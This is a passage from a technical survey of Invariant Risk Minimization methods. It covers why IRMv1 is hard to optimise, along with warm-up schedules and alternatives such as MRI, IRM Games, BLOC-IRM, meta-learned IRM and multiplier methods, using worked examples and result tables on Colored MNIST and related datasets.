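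The reported results are nevertheless better than IRMv1's. Yoshida and Slavakis tested a linear problem with five causes and five effects, measuring the mean squared error of the weights on the causes. With noise scales of 0.2 and 1 in the two training environments, the error was 0.80 for IRMv1 and 0.22 for mm-IRMv1. With more similar scales, 0.2 and 0.6, the error was 1.42 for IRMv1 and 1.01 for mm-IRMv1, which is about the same as the error of 1 for a null predictor.

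On Colored MNIST with ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11.7 million parameters, IRMv1 scored 64.7%, mm-IRMv1 66.8% and v-IRMv1 68.1%. IRMv1's training penalty was close to zero during the last 50 passes through the data, while mm-IRMv1 and v-IRMv1 had larger penalties and higher test accuracy. These two methods both change the form of the penalty and add extrapolation, so the comparisons do not isolate the benefit of extrapolation. Yoshida and Slavakis also selected the Colored MNIST models using data from the test environment. On PACS, a dataset whose environments are visual styles such as photographs and cartoons, they selected models using only training environments, and ERM scored 76.7%, higher than any IRM method they tried.

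## Optimising the penalised loss

With the flip rates of the original Colored MNIST, the best predictor that passes the scalar test is the digit rule, as intended. Training with IRMv1 still often fails to find it, because the penalised loss has several local minima and the starting point determines which one gradient descent reaches.

### Ellipsoids that meet at separate points

For a linear predictor with weights v and squared loss, the derivative in one environment is zero when

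v · G(v − u) = 0

Here G is the matrix of average products between the inputs, and u is the least-squares solution in that environment. The equation describes an ellipsoid centred at u/2 that passes through u and the origin. The predictors with zero penalty are the points where all the environments' ellipsoids meet, so they include the null predictor, which lies at the origin.

Arjovsky and colleagues point out that these meeting points can form several disconnected pieces, one of which contains the null predictor. In the running example, the ellipses for s = 10 and s = 20 meet only at (0, 0) and (1, 0). The penalty is positive everywhere else, so a large λ creates two low regions separated by higher loss. The loss is non-convex, and the result depends on where training starts. The pieces can also be connected. In the version with ten causes, the null predictor and the true weights lie on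 the same sphere, and the risk falls steadily along it from the null predictor to the true weights.

The angle at which the ellipses meet determines how much increasing λ helps. In the running example, they are tangent at (1, 0). Along the valley floor, the summed penalty is about 0.2·v2⁴, where v2 is the weight on X2, while the summed risk falls by about 30·v2. Balancing the two gives a leftover weight of about (37.5/λ)^(1/3), which is why increasing λ a thousandfold removed so little of it. In the two-bit model with the original flip rates, the ellipses cross at the digit rule, so the leftover weight on the colour is about 105/λ, or 0.01 at λ = 10,000.

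### How a strong penalty flattens the predictions

A one-dimensional slice of the two-bit model shows how a large penalty weight can trap gradient descent near the zero predictor. The predictor c·X1 uses only the digit and has its lowest risk at c = 0.5. In both training environments, the derivative of its risk with respect to the dummy classifier w, at w = 1, is c(c − 0.5). The summed penalty is therefore 2c²(c − 0.5)², which is zero at c = 0 as well as at c = 0.5, and the summed risk is 1 − c + c².

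| c | Summed risk | Summed penalty | Loss, λ = 1 | Loss, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.0032 | 0.91 | 32.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.0078 | 0.82 | 78.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.0032 | 0.76 | 32.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At λ = 1 the loss decreases steadily from c = 0 to c = 0.5. Once λ exceeds 16, the loss has a second local minimum near c = 0, separated by a hump from the one at c = 0.5. At λ = 10,000, training that starts below about c = 0.25 converges to c = 0.0001. This local minimum remains when the model also has a weight on the colour.

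A new network is likely to start on the side of the hump where the quickest way to reduce the penalty is to shrink every output. This is because its outputs are not yet related to the labels, so for squared loss the derivative is the average squared output.

*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the Colored MNIST experiment, reports this as the most common failure. When the penalty was too strong relative to the risk, the network returned the same value for every image, and accuracy stayed at 50% in every environment. The paper attributes this to the zero penalty of a constant output, but the risk still pulls the model away from zero. The network fails to recover because of the hump, since any growth in the outputs raises the penalty faster than it lowers the risk.

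### Starting with ordinary training

The usual remedy on Colored MNIST is to keep λ at 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps and then abruptly raise it to a value between 100 and 1,000,000. At λ = 1 the penalty has little effect, so the first phase is close to ERM.

In the two-bit model, ERM's solution has a weight of 0.29 on the digit and 0.60 on the colour. Its derivative is −0.042 in one training environment and +0.042 in the other. From that point the penalty's gradient raises the digit's weight and lowers the colour's, and following the valley leads to the digit rule. The model thus learns the wrong rule during the warm-up, with outputs of roughly the right size, and the penalty can then correct it.

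The reimplementer found a similar remedy before seeing the original code, raising λ a little from zero in each pass through the data. Training accuracy then exceeded 70% and test accuracy 60%, but runs remained unstable across random seeds, and the reimplementer decided when to stop them by watching test accuracy. When the penalty was too weak, the model performed as it did under ERM, with more than 80% accuracy in training and about 10% in the test environment.

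If the warm-up runs too long, a large network can also memorise its training labels, and by Yoshida and Slavakis's inequality the penalty is then almost zero and can do little to correct this. The short program that Arjovsky and colleagues give for their linear example has no warm-up, but it starts every weight at 1, well away from the null predictor.

### What the penalty can do while a feature is still small

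Wang and colleagues analyse this early phase using Lev Landau's theory of magnets, treating the training loss as the magnet's energy and the strength of a learned feature as its magnetisation. The theory describes a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetisation by expanding the energy in powers of the magnetisation. The coefficient of the square determines whether the magnetisation is zero, and the coefficient of the fourth power limits how large it grows.

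Their simplest model is the one described earlier, with a single coefficient β = wθ and the averages c (of X·Y) and q (of X²). The strength of weight decay is μ. We can derive whether the model starts to learn the feature in four steps.

1. Without a penalty, the loss is a constant − c·wθ + ½q·w²θ² + ½μ(w² + θ²).
2. Near zero only the second-order terms matter, −c·wθ + ½μ(w² + θ²). If c is positive and larger than μ, increasing both weights together lowers the loss, so zero is unstable and the model starts to learn the feature. The weights grow at the rate c − μ.
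3. The IRMv1 penalty is λ(qβ² − cβ)². Multiplied out with β = wθ, it has terms of fourth, sixth and eighth order in the weights: λc²·w²θ², −2λcq·w³θ³ and λq²·w⁴θ⁴.
4. None of these terms is of second order, so the condition c > μ does not involve λ. However strong the penalty is, it cannot stop the feature from starting to grow. It can only limit the size at which growth stops.

With constants from one of their experiments (c = 0.5, q = 2.25, μ = 0.2), the unpenalised coefficient settles at 0.133. A second-order penalty, on w², makes the coefficient exactly zero at strengths of 1.05 or more, while a pure fourth-order penalty leaves it at about 0.024 at a strength of 10 and 0.003 at 100.

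Early in training, λ therefore does not affect which feature the model learns first, and the features' weights grow at the same relative rates as under ERM. On the original Colored MNIST, the average product with the label is 0.7 for the colour and 0.5 for the digit. If weight decay is negligible, the digit's weights grow about 27-fold in the time that the colour's weights take to grow a hundredfold.

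The fourth-order term does not favour the stable feature for its stability either. It penalises any feature that predicts the label, and penalises stronger predictors more. With several environments, its coefficient is the average of c² over them, which is 0.25 for the digit and 0.5 for the colour. If the null predictor has the same risk in every environment, penalising the variance of the risks instead gives a coefficient equal to the variance of c, which is zero for the digit and 0.01 for the colour.

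The analysis is compatible with the collapse to a constant. The outputs start to grow, but at λ = 10,000 the digit's coefficient stops near 0.0001, the low point in the one-dimensional slice. The analysis also fits a result in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*. On the original Colored MNIST with a penalty weight of 10,000, IRMv1's loss was 0.69 in both training and test, the loss from giving every image a probability of 50%. Yet its accuracy averaged 73% in training and 23% in test, with a large spread between runs. So in many runs the outputs were almost zero but their signs still followed the colour.

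Wang and colleagues measured the onset of learning in single-feature simulations by checking whether a small disturbance grew or died out. Penalties without a second-order term barely changed the onset, and the formulas matched the measurements to within 0.000005. Small ReLU networks showed the same qualitative differences between penalties, though at different values of λ. The theory is exact only for the simplest model, and for other models it holds only when the coefficients are small. At larger coefficients, the negative sixth-order term makes IRM's response to λ uneven, with sudden drops at large λ.

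### Conflicting gradients

In the one-dimensional slice, the risk pushes c up towards 0.5, while the penalty pushes it down when c is below 0.25. In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen and colleagues report that such conflicts between the gradients of the risk and the penalty are common across several methods and many penalty weights. On a modified Colored MNIST, IRMv1 needed an exhaustive search over λ and the warm-up length to reach its best result.

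They propose treating the risk and the penalty as two objectives instead of minimising their weighted sum. A predictor is *Pareto optimal* if no other predictor is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Minimising a weighted sum can miss some of these predictors. Suppose three predictors have (risk, penalty) values of (1, 0), (0.6, 0.7) and (0, 1). All three are Pareto optimal. With λ as the weight on the penalty, the second has a lower sum than the first only if λ is below 0.57, and a lower sum than the third only if λ is above 2, so no λ selects it.

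Their optimiser, PAIR-o, adjusts the weights during training to find a direction that lowers the objectives despite the conflict. They also penalise the variance of the risks as a third objective. Chen and colleagues report that IRMv1 trained with PAIR-o performed well on six datasets from WILDS, a collection whose environments differ naturally. A companion rule for choosing among trained models improved the selected models by up to 10% on three datasets from DomainBed, a standard test suite for this kind of problem.

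On the original Colored MNIST, the digit rule has zero penalty and the lowest risk of any zero-penalty predictor, so a large enough λ always favours it. The main obstacle there is reaching the digit rule during optimisation, rather than the unreachable middle predictor. A multi-objective method does not avoid this difficulty entirely. At c = 0.1 in the slice, any change that lowers the risk raises the penalty, so a method that requires both to improve would stop immediately.

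### A constraint with a single low point

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* changes the constraint instead of the optimiser. Its test case is a regression with one invariant and one spurious input. The invariant input matches the label with probability 0.75 in every environment and is otherwise random. The spurious input matches it with probability 1 in one training environment, 0.8 in the other and 0 in the test environment.

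Four predictors satisfy the gradient condition, by the same algebra as in the two-bit model:

| Weights (invariant, spurious) | Mean squared error, training | Mean squared error, test |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.75, 0) | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| (0.667, 0.236) | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| (0.667, −0.236) | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The paper reports gradient descent runs from several starting points with a penalty weight of 50,000. The endpoint depended heavily on the starting point, and most runs did not reach the invariant predictor (0.75, 0).

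Weakening the condition so that the derivatives only have to be equal in the two environments, rather than both zero, gave worse results. The permitted weights then form two crossing lines, one where the spurious weight is zero and one where the invariant weight is 0.667. Near the invariant predictor, the loss has a saddle point, which attracts runs from some directions and repels them in others. Some runs first approached the line of invariant predictors, but every run ended at a predictor that uses the spurious input.

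The paper's own proposal, which it calls MRI, requires the average product of output and label to be the same in every environment:

E[ o·Y ] is equal across environments

For a linear predictor, this average is linear in the weights. In the test case the condition is 0.75·w1 + w2 = 0.75·w1 + 0.8·w2, so the spurious weight w2 must be zero. The constraint is now a straight line and the risk is convex, which leaves a single minimum at (0.75, 0) that every run reached. For general linear problems, the paper proves that MRI removes all spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features and the averages of feature times label vary enough.

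MRI requires the labels and the invariant features each to have the same distribution in every environment. The running example violates both requirements. Its E[o·Y] is s(v1 + 2·v2), which is the same at s = 10 and s = 20 only if v1 = −2·v2. Every such predictor is uncorrelated with Y, so the null predictor has the lowest risk among them, and MRI does not use the cause of Y.

On the original Colored MNIST, which meets the requirements, MRI had a test accuracy of 63% and IRMv1 had 23%, both with a penalty weight of 10,000.

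### Batch size

The original Colored MNIST experiment computed every gradient from all 50,000 training images at once, and most later papers copied it. Zhang and colleagues compared this with batches of about 1,000 images for seven methods. They also tried three techniques designed for training with large batches, of which the best was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which steers training away from narrow minima. These are average accuracies over their range of test environments:

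| Method | Full batch | Full batch with SAM | Small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.13% | 67.79% | 68.33% |
| IRMv0 | 65.39% | 66.99% | 68.37% |
| Average of seven methods | 67.02% | 67.63% | 68.44% |

IRMv0 penalises the gradient of a classifier that it also trains, so in principle it can shrink the penalty by rescaling. With small batches, it performed as well as IRMv1.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that full-batch gradients contain no randomness, so training gets stuck in narrow local minima that noisier gradients would escape. Small batches also narrowed the differences between the methods, which suggests that some published rankings reflect the optimiser more than the objective. For IRMv1, though, the gain closes only about a fifth of the gap to the grey-image model's 73.39%.

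### Letting training set λ

The augmented Lagrangian method, an older technique from constrained optimisation, reduces the need for a huge λ. For each environment, it adds to the loss that environment's derivative times a multiplier. After each step, the multiplier accumulates whatever derivative remains. If an environment's derivative stays positive, its multiplier keeps growing until it is large enough to push the derivative towards zero, so λ can stay moderate.

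*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* applied this to IRMv1 on the original Colored MNIST, with a penalty weight of 1 instead of 10,000. Test accuracy rose from 23% to 66%. The objective had the same constraint in both cases, so the plain penalty failed because of optimisation. With a weight of 1, the one-dimensional slice has no hump. But the test loss remained at 0.69, no better than the null predictor's, so the model's confidence still depended on colour.

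Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, make λ trainable. They build on an earlier paper by Lai and Wang, which interprets the IRMv1 penalty as a total variation, here a measure of how much the risk changes as the classifier w varies. The earlier paper replaces the average squared gradient with the square of the average absolute gradient. It also argues that λ should depend on the representation Φ, but gives no practical way to compute λ.

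In the 2025 method, a second set of parameters, Ψ, maps the parameters of Φ to λ. Training alternates between updating Φ to lower the whole loss and updating Ψ to raise the penalty term. The paper calls any solution of this game a *semi-Nash equilibrium*, in which Ψ is the best response to Φ, and Φ is the best choice given that Ψ will respond this way.

Since the penalty is never negative, updates to Ψ push λ upwards, more strongly when the penalty is large. The effect resembles a warm-up schedule that adapts to the model. Instead of λ, the user must choose the form of the function that produces it and the learning rate for Ψ. Wang, Lai and Zhong report that the method beat the fixed-λ total-variation version in most of their experiments.

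Their convergence theorem gives little further assurance. It scales the k-th update to length 1/k^p, with p greater than 1, so the lengths have a finite sum (about 1.64 for p = 2) and the parameters must converge whatever the directions of the updates. The theorem does not show that they converge to an equilibrium.

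## Methods that solve the constraint directly

IRMv1 replaces the inner optimisation problems with a penalty. Other methods keep both levels of the exact objective and train a classifier for each environment alongside the representation.

*An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) describes two general ways to compute how the lower-level solution of a two-level problem responds to a change in the upper-level variable. *Unrolling* replaces the solution with the result of a few gradient steps and differentiates through those steps. *Implicit differentiation* differentiates the condition that the lower-level gradient is zero at the solution, which requires the lower-level problem's second derivatives. Both are easiest to justify when the lower level has exactly one solution.

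The exact objective does not fit this pattern because it has one lower-level problem per environment, and a single classifier has to solve all of them. For most representations, no such classifier exists. If Φ keeps both inputs of the running example, the best linear classifier is (0.091, 0.909) in one environment and (0.048, 0.952) in the other. A method that keeps the two levels therefore needs a rule for environments whose best classifiers differ.

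### A game between environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* gives each environment e its own classifier w_e on a shared representation Φ. All environments predict with the average of these classifiers, w_av. With m environments, the constraint on each classifier is

w_e ∈ arg min over w̄ of R^e( (1/m)·[ w̄ + Σ w_q ] ∘ Φ ), where the sum runs over all q other than e

So w_e must be the best choice for its own environment, given the other classifiers.

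This is the condition for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Here the players are the environments, the choices are the classifiers, and a lower risk is a better outcome. Suppose Φ keeps only X1 in the running example, so the best coefficient is 1 in both environments. The coefficients 1 and 1 form an equilibrium, and so do 3 and −1, because both pairs average 1 and changing either coefficient alone would move the average away from 1.

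The paper's main theorem is that the averages of the equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors. It assumes that adding any two classifiers in the class of allowed classifiers, or multiplying one by a number, gives another classifier in the class.

**Every invariant predictor gives an equilibrium.** Suppose w is the best classifier on Φ in every environment, and write it as any average of m classifiers, one for each environment. Then no environment can lower its risk by replacing its own classifier. If one could, the new average would also belong to the class and would have a lower risk than w in that environment, which contradicts the assumption that w is the best there.

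**Every equilibrium gives an invariant predictor.** Suppose the average is not the best classifier in environment e, so some w′ in the class has a lower risk there. Environment e could then replace its classifier with m·w′ minus the sum of the other environments' classifiers, which makes the average exactly w′. Closure guarantees that this replacement is in the class. The replacement lowers the risk in environment e, so the original choices were not an equilibrium.

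Linear classifiers, kernel methods and sums of any number of simple models all satisfy the closure condition. Networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) satisfy it only approximately, and only if their depth is unlimited. The proof still holds with this approximation if the loss changes at a bounded rate, as cross-entropy does. A network of fixed size does not satisfy the condition, since the sum of two networks with 390 hidden units each generally needs 780.

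The theorem applies to nonlinear classifiers, so unlike IRMv1 the game does not need to restrict w to one number. Theorem 9, the 2019 guarantee for unseen environments, also carries over to the game when the models are linear. But the theorem does not show how to reach an equilibrium, and none exists if there is no invariant predictor on Φ.

### Why the representation may stay fixed, and when it may not

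In F-IRM, one version of the method, Φ is the identity, so every classifier takes the raw input. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* supports this choice with a second theorem, which assumes that the candidate representations are invertible and smooth, and that the classifiers may be any functions whose p-th power has a finite integral. Under these conditions, the game played on the raw input finds every invariant predictor in this class that any of the representations could give.

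An invertible Φ loses no information, because a classifier can undo Φ and then compute anything that another classifier could compute from the raw input. So if some function of the raw input had a lower risk than w∘Φ in one environment, some function of Φ(X) would too, and w∘Φ would not be invariant.

The theorem also assumes that at least one invariant predictor exists on an invertible representation, which excludes the problems for which IRM was designed. An invertible Φ cannot discard the colour of a digit. With unrestricted classifiers, such a Φ elicits an invariant predictor only if the average label given the whole input is the same in every environment, and in that case ERM has the same solution with unlimited data. Colored MNIST does not meet this condition. A red image of a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with a probability of 92% in the first training environment and 96% in the second,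 so the game on raw images has no equilibrium.

An appendix contains an argument that F-IRM still recovers the causes of Y when the input also contains other variables. The argument drops a term that is zero only if the noise in Y is unrelated to every input, but the stated assumption is only that the noise is unrelated to the causes. In the running example, X2 contains the noise in Y, and a classifier that uses both inputs has a risk below 1, compared with 10 for the causal classifier.

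In that example, if the classifiers are linear and use both inputs, and each turn finds the exact best response to the other classifier, the first environment's turn puts the average at (0.091, 0.909) and the second's puts it at (0.048, 0.952). The average alternates between these two regressions forever. These moves drive the classifiers apart, and in each round the weight on X2 rises by 0.087 in one classifier and falls by 0.087 in the other.

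Limiting the size of the weights stops the drift. A third theorem in the paper states that linear classifiers with bounded weights always have an equilibrium if the loss is convex, and that the average of the equilibrium classifiers is invariant if none of their weights lie at the limit. But in this example one weight on X2 reaches the limit, and the game settles at (0.091, 0.909). This is the regression solution for the environment with s = 10, which relies almost entirely on X2.

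### Playing the game

No known algorithm is guaranteed to find an equilibrium in games of this kind. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* uses *best response dynamics*, in which the players take turns to improve their own choice:

1. In the version called V-IRM, take a gradient step on Φ that lowers the summed risk of the current average classifier. In F-IRM, skip this step.
2. Take a gradient step on w_1 that lowers the risk of the average classifier in environment 1.
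3. Do the same for every other environment in turn.
4. Recompute the average, and repeat from the first step.

The step on Φ treats the current average classifier as fixed, so it is an ordinary ERM step and does not favour representations on which an equilibrium exists.

The experiments used Colored MNIST with 30,000 images in each training environment and ten runs per method. These are the mean accuracies with their standard deviations:

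| Model | Training | Test, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.88 ± 0.16% | 10.45 ± 0.66% |
| Worst-environment training | 84.25 ± 0.43% | 15.24 ± 2.45% |
| F-IRM | 63.37 ± 1.14% | 59.91 ± 2.69% |
| V-IRM | 63.97 ± 1.03% | 49.06 ± 3.43% |
| IRMv1 | 59.27 ± 4.39% | 62.75 ± 9.59% |
| ERM on grey images | 71.81 ± 0.47% | 71.36 ± 0.65% |

The paper emphasises that its method has lower variance than IRMv1, but this advantage depends on an unusually variable IRMv1 baseline. In the 2019 experiment, IRMv1's standard deviation was only 2.5 points, about the same as F-IRM's.

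Results on three related datasets were mixed. On Colored Fashion MNIST, which replaces digits with clothing and footwear, V-IRM scored 70.19 ± 1.47% and IRMv1 55.25 ± 12.42%. On coloured circles and squares, all three methods were close to 50%, although the grey model reached 67%. In the third dataset, the misleading feature is a small patch of noise whose position depends on the label. V-IRM scored 47.70% in training, which is below chance, and 61.46% in the test environment, where the relation between patch and label is reversed. It had therefore learned the reverse of the training relation.

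Training did not converge in any of these experiments. On Colored Fashion MNIST, the accuracy of the average classifier swung between about 88% and 75%. Its predictions followed the colour when accuracy was high and were almost uncorrelated with colour when accuracy was low. According to the paper, the errors that remain when accuracy is high are on images whose colour does not match their label. The environment with p = 0.2 has twice as many of these as the one with p = 0.1, so its classifier learns to counteract the colour. When the other environment takes its turn, colour again helps on most of its images, so its classifier restores the correlation with colour.

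The experimenters waited until the oscillations looked stable, then stopped training as soon as training accuracy fell below a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy plot. This rule works only if one already knows that the right predictor is the less accurate one. The theorem also does not apply to the resulting model, because its classifiers were still oscillating and so were not in equilibrium.

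### BLOC-IRM: separate classifiers that must agree

Zhang and colleagues object that the game returns an ensemble, whereas the goal of IRM is a single predictor. This matters little for linear classifiers, because their average is also a linear classifier. But a neural network usually can't represent the average of several networks of its own size. Zhang and colleagues instead propose BLOC-IRM, which requires the classifiers to be identical.

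The method starts with two lower-level problems. The first finds, for each environment, the classifier w_e with the lowest risk on Φ in that environment alone. The second replaces the w_e with the closest set of identical classifiers, each equal to the average w*. This differs from the game, where each classifier takes the others into account.

The average w* need not be the best classifier in any environment. Zhang and colleagues found that, on Colored MNIST, the gradients of the environments' risks at w* stayed large throughout training. They therefore added a penalty to the upper-level problem:

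minimise over Φ: Σ [ R^e(w*∘Φ) + γ·‖∇_w R^e(w*∘Φ)‖² ]

The penalty applies to the gradient with respect to the whole classifier, whereas IRMv1 penalizes the gradient with respect to a single multiplier. With the penalty weighted by γ = 1,000,000, the gradients fell quickly in both environments.

One update has three steps. To illustrate them with the running example, suppose Φ keeps both inputs, the shared classifier is (0.5, 0.5), the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.01.

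1. Each environment starts from the shared classifier and takes one gradient step on its own risk. The environment with s = 10 moves to (0.5, 0.545) and the other to (0.5, 0.595).
2. The method averages the two, which gives (0.5, 0.57), and both environments adopt the result.
3. The method updates Φ to lower the summed risk plus γ times the squared gradients, measured at the new shared classifier. Since step 1 depends on Φ, this update also differentiates through step 1, which is unrolling with a single step.

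A classifier that took one step on the average of the two risks would also land on (0.5, 0.57). With plain gradient descent, the separate classifiers in BLOC-IRM therefore have no effect of their own, and steps 1 and 2 amount to an ERM step on a shared classifier. The match is not exact in the experiments, because each classifier had its own optimiser. BLOC-IRM thus reduces to IRMv0, the variant that penalises the gradient of a trainable classifier, except that the classifier's update leaves out the penalty and the update to Φ accounts for how the classifier will move.

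The objective also lets Φ reduce the penalty by shrinking the inputs, a loophole that Arjovsky and colleagues had closed by fixing the classifier. Suppose the lower-level problems are solved exactly. For the representation that keeps both inputs, w* is then (0.069, 0.931), the summed risk is 0.94, and the penalty is 0.26, or about 263,000 after multiplying by γ. If Φ shrinks both inputs by a factor of a thousand, the best classifiers grow by the same factor, so the predictions and risks stay the same, but the penalty falls by a factor of a million. The total is then 1.2, lower than the 15 for a representation that keeps only X1. Training may never reach this point, since the classifier takes one small step at a time, but nothing in the objective prevents it.

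The experiments nevertheless favour BLOC-IRM. Zhang and colleagues compared it with seven other IRM variants, using small batches and many test environments. Each cell of the table gives the average accuracy, then the gap between the best and worst environments in percentage points.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored Fashion MNIST | Coloured objects | CIFAR-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 68.33 / 2.04 | 68.76 / 1.45 | 64.42 / 4.18 | 61.49 / 7.17 |
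| IRMv0 | 68.37 / 1.32 | 69.07 / 1.36 | 62.39 / 5.36 | 60.14 / 8.83 |
| IRM Games | 67.73 / 1.67 | 67.49 / 1.82 | 62.88 / 5.59 | 60.44 / 6.72 |
| BLOC-IRM | 69.47 / 1.04 | 69.43 / 1.14 | 65.97 / 4.10 | 63.69 / 4.89 |

(CIFAR-MNIST pairs photographs of birds and planes with the digits 0 and 1, and the digit is the spurious feature.)

BLOC-IRM's advantage is consistent but small. On Colored MNIST, it gained about one point over IRMv1 but remained four points behind the grey model. It beat the other variants when the two training environments were closer together (p = 0.1 and 0.15), with 68.72% against 67.36% for IRMv1. When the environments had different proportions of the two classes, risk extrapolation was slightly ahead, with 66.45% against 66.32% for BLOC-IRM.

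A further experiment suggests that the gain comes from the penalty. With IRMv1's single-multiplier penalty in the upper level, the two-level method scored 67.14% on Colored MNIST, lower than ordinary IRMv1. With the penalties from risk extrapolation and Fishr, it scored about 63%.

### Meta-learned IRM

Bae and colleagues adapt *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), a method that searches for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. Their version treats each environment as a task. For every environment i, it takes one gradient step on that environment's risk, starting from the current weights θ:

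θ_i = θ − α·∇R^i(θ)

It then measures the risk of the adapted network θ_i in the *other* environments and updates θ to lower the sum of these risks plus a penalty on their standard deviation. The idea is that a step towards a spurious feature that is strong in one environment will raise the risk in another.

In an ablation on Colored MNIST, accuracy at p = 0.9 was 13.6%, about what ERM gives, when the inner step and the outer loss used the same environment. With different environments it was 70.4 ± 0.9%, compared with 66.9 ± 2.5% for IRMv1. Accuracy was 64.2% without the standard-deviation term and 59.1% when the outer update ignored how the inner step depended on θ.

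The method also performed better than IRMv1 with little data and with many classes. With half the usual images, it scored 68.3% at p = 0.9, compared with 58.5% for IRMv1. With ten classes it scored 73.4%, but both methods had training accuracy above 75%, the most a classifier using only the digit could reach. The method's training accuracy was 79.5%.

Bae and colleagues present this as a solution of the ideal two-level objective. But the inner step updates every layer of the network, while the definition of invariance holds Φ fixed and changes only the classifier. They respond that MAML's inner step mostly changes the last layer. In their own network, the first two layers gave very similar outputs before and after the step, while the classifier's outputs differed more.

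The running example shows that the two objectives can still disagree. For small α, the risk of the adapted network in environment j is approximately

R^j(θ) − α·∇R^i(θ)·∇R^j(θ)

The method therefore favours weights at which the environments' gradients point the same way. They do so at the causal predictor X1, because in both environments the risk falls as X2 gains weight, and one inner step already moves the model towards X2. With α = 0.01, the outer risks are 8.2 and 3.4 for X1 (sum 11.6) and 0.48 and 0.46 for the ERM predictor (sum 0.94). The ERM predictor has both the lower sum and the smaller standard deviation, so the meta-learned IRM objective is lower for it whatever the weight on the standard-deviation term.

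The experiment with two spurious features is further evidence that the method enforces something other than the exact constraint. A representation that combines the colour and the corner patch satisfies the constraint with very low training risk, so an exact solver should return it. Meta-learned IRM did not, and scored 58.1% at p = 0.1 and 54.5% at p = 0.9, while IRMv1 scored 93.5% and 13.4%. Because it did not solve the stated problem, meta-learned IRM did better than IRMv1 in the test environment, but not much better than guessing.

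### Multipliers for each environment

Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023), in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, replace each lower-level problem with the condition that its gradient is zero:

∇_w R^e(w∘Φ) = 0 for every training environment e

The claimed equivalence to the exact objective holds when the risk is convex in the parameters of w, which may not be the case if w is a network with hidden layers.

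To enforce the condition, they use the *alternating direction method of multipliers*, which splits a problem into parts and adds running corrections until the parts agree. Each environment has its own copy w_e of the classifier and two corrections, u_e and v_e. The method repeats four steps:

1. Lower R^e(w_e) + (ρ₀/2)·‖w_e − w + u_e‖² + (ρ₁/2)·‖∇R^e(w_e) + v_e‖² by gradient descent on w_e.
2. Set the shared classifier w to the average of w_e + u_e over the environments.
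3. Add the remaining disagreement, w_e − w, to u_e.
4. Add the remaining gradient, ∇R^e(w_e), to v_e.

The corrections stop changing only when the constraint holds, meaning that every copy equals the shared classifier and every gradient is zero. The penalty weights ρ₀ and ρ₁ can therefore stay moderate (both start at 10), much as in the augmented Lagrangian version of IRMv1.

The method is exact only in w. An outer loop updates Φ with gradient steps on the summed risk, as in V-IRM, without multipliers. If the constraint has no solution for the current Φ, the corrections keep growing, much as the classifiers in the game drift apart.

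On a small linear problem similar to the running example, the squared error of the weights on the causes was 0.183 for this method, 0.280 for IRM and 0.827 for ERM. The errors of the weights on the other inputs were almost the same (0.184, 0.290 and 0.824). Alesiani and colleagues also designed a version for environments that arrive one after another, such as hospitals that contribute their records in turn. It uses the distribution over the weights learned so far as a prior for the next environment. They report a test accuracy above 45% on Colored MNIST in this setting, which is better than existing methods for sequential data but still worse than guessing. They chose the hyperparameters on the test environment.

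### Which departures the methods remove

IRMv1 restricts the classifier to one number, replaces the constraint with a penalty, and replaces populations with samples. The table shows how the other methods handle the first two of these changes.

| Method | Classifier | What makes it optimal in each environment | What trains Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | The number 1.0 | Gradient penalty | Risk and gradient penalty |
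| IRM Games | Linear or a network | Training steps for each environment in turn | Pooled risk, or nothing if Φ is fixed |
| BLOC-IRM | The network's output head | Penalty on the head's whole gradient | Risk and the same penalty |
| Meta-learned IRM | None separate from Φ | Nothing | Risk in other environments after a step in one |
| Multiplier method | Linear or a network | Multipliers on each environment's gradient | Pooled risk |

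Removing the penalty does not help if the classifier stays linear. Kamath and colleagues showed that the constraint allows exactly the same predictors whether the classifier is linear on any number of features or a single scalar multiplier. A perfect solver for either version would therefore return the mixed predictor of the two-bit model.

Suppose that in the game Φ outputs the mixed predictor and each environment controls one multiplier. If both multipliers are 1, their average is 1, which is the best multiplier in both training environments. Neither environment can lower its risk by changing its own multiplier, so the mixed predictor is a Nash equilibrium even though it uses the colour.

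The predictor stops being an equilibrium if each environment may choose any function of its output. Among images with X1 = 1 whose colour disagrees with the digit, the output is 0.294, but the average label is 0.385 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. The best function at that output therefore differs between environments, so no equilibrium exists on this representation. With 25,000 images per environment, the difference between the two averages is about five times its standard error, so a solver could detect it. Wald and colleagues' calibration penalty closes the same gap without a second level of optimization.

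Zhang and colleagues argue that IRMv1 fails in the two-bit model because its penalty assumes a linear predictor, and that BLOC-IRM avoids this by penalising the gradient of the head. If the head is the usual linear last layer, the set of accepted predictors does not change. They trained networks at the flip rates of the failing example and reported these results:

| | IRMv1 | ERM | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
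| Mean accuracy over the test environments | 76.9% | 83.1% | 84.2% |
| Gap between best and worst environment | 27.7 points | 13.8 points | 11.0 points |

A perfect digit reader would score 90% with no gap. But accuracy is a poor test of this failure, which in the two-bit model changes only the predictor's confidence, not the classes it predicts. So the gaps in the table must come from something the two-bit model leaves out, such as misread digits. Zhang and colleagues describe the advantage over ERM as not strong enough and say the method's main purpose is to replace the ensemble with a single predictor.

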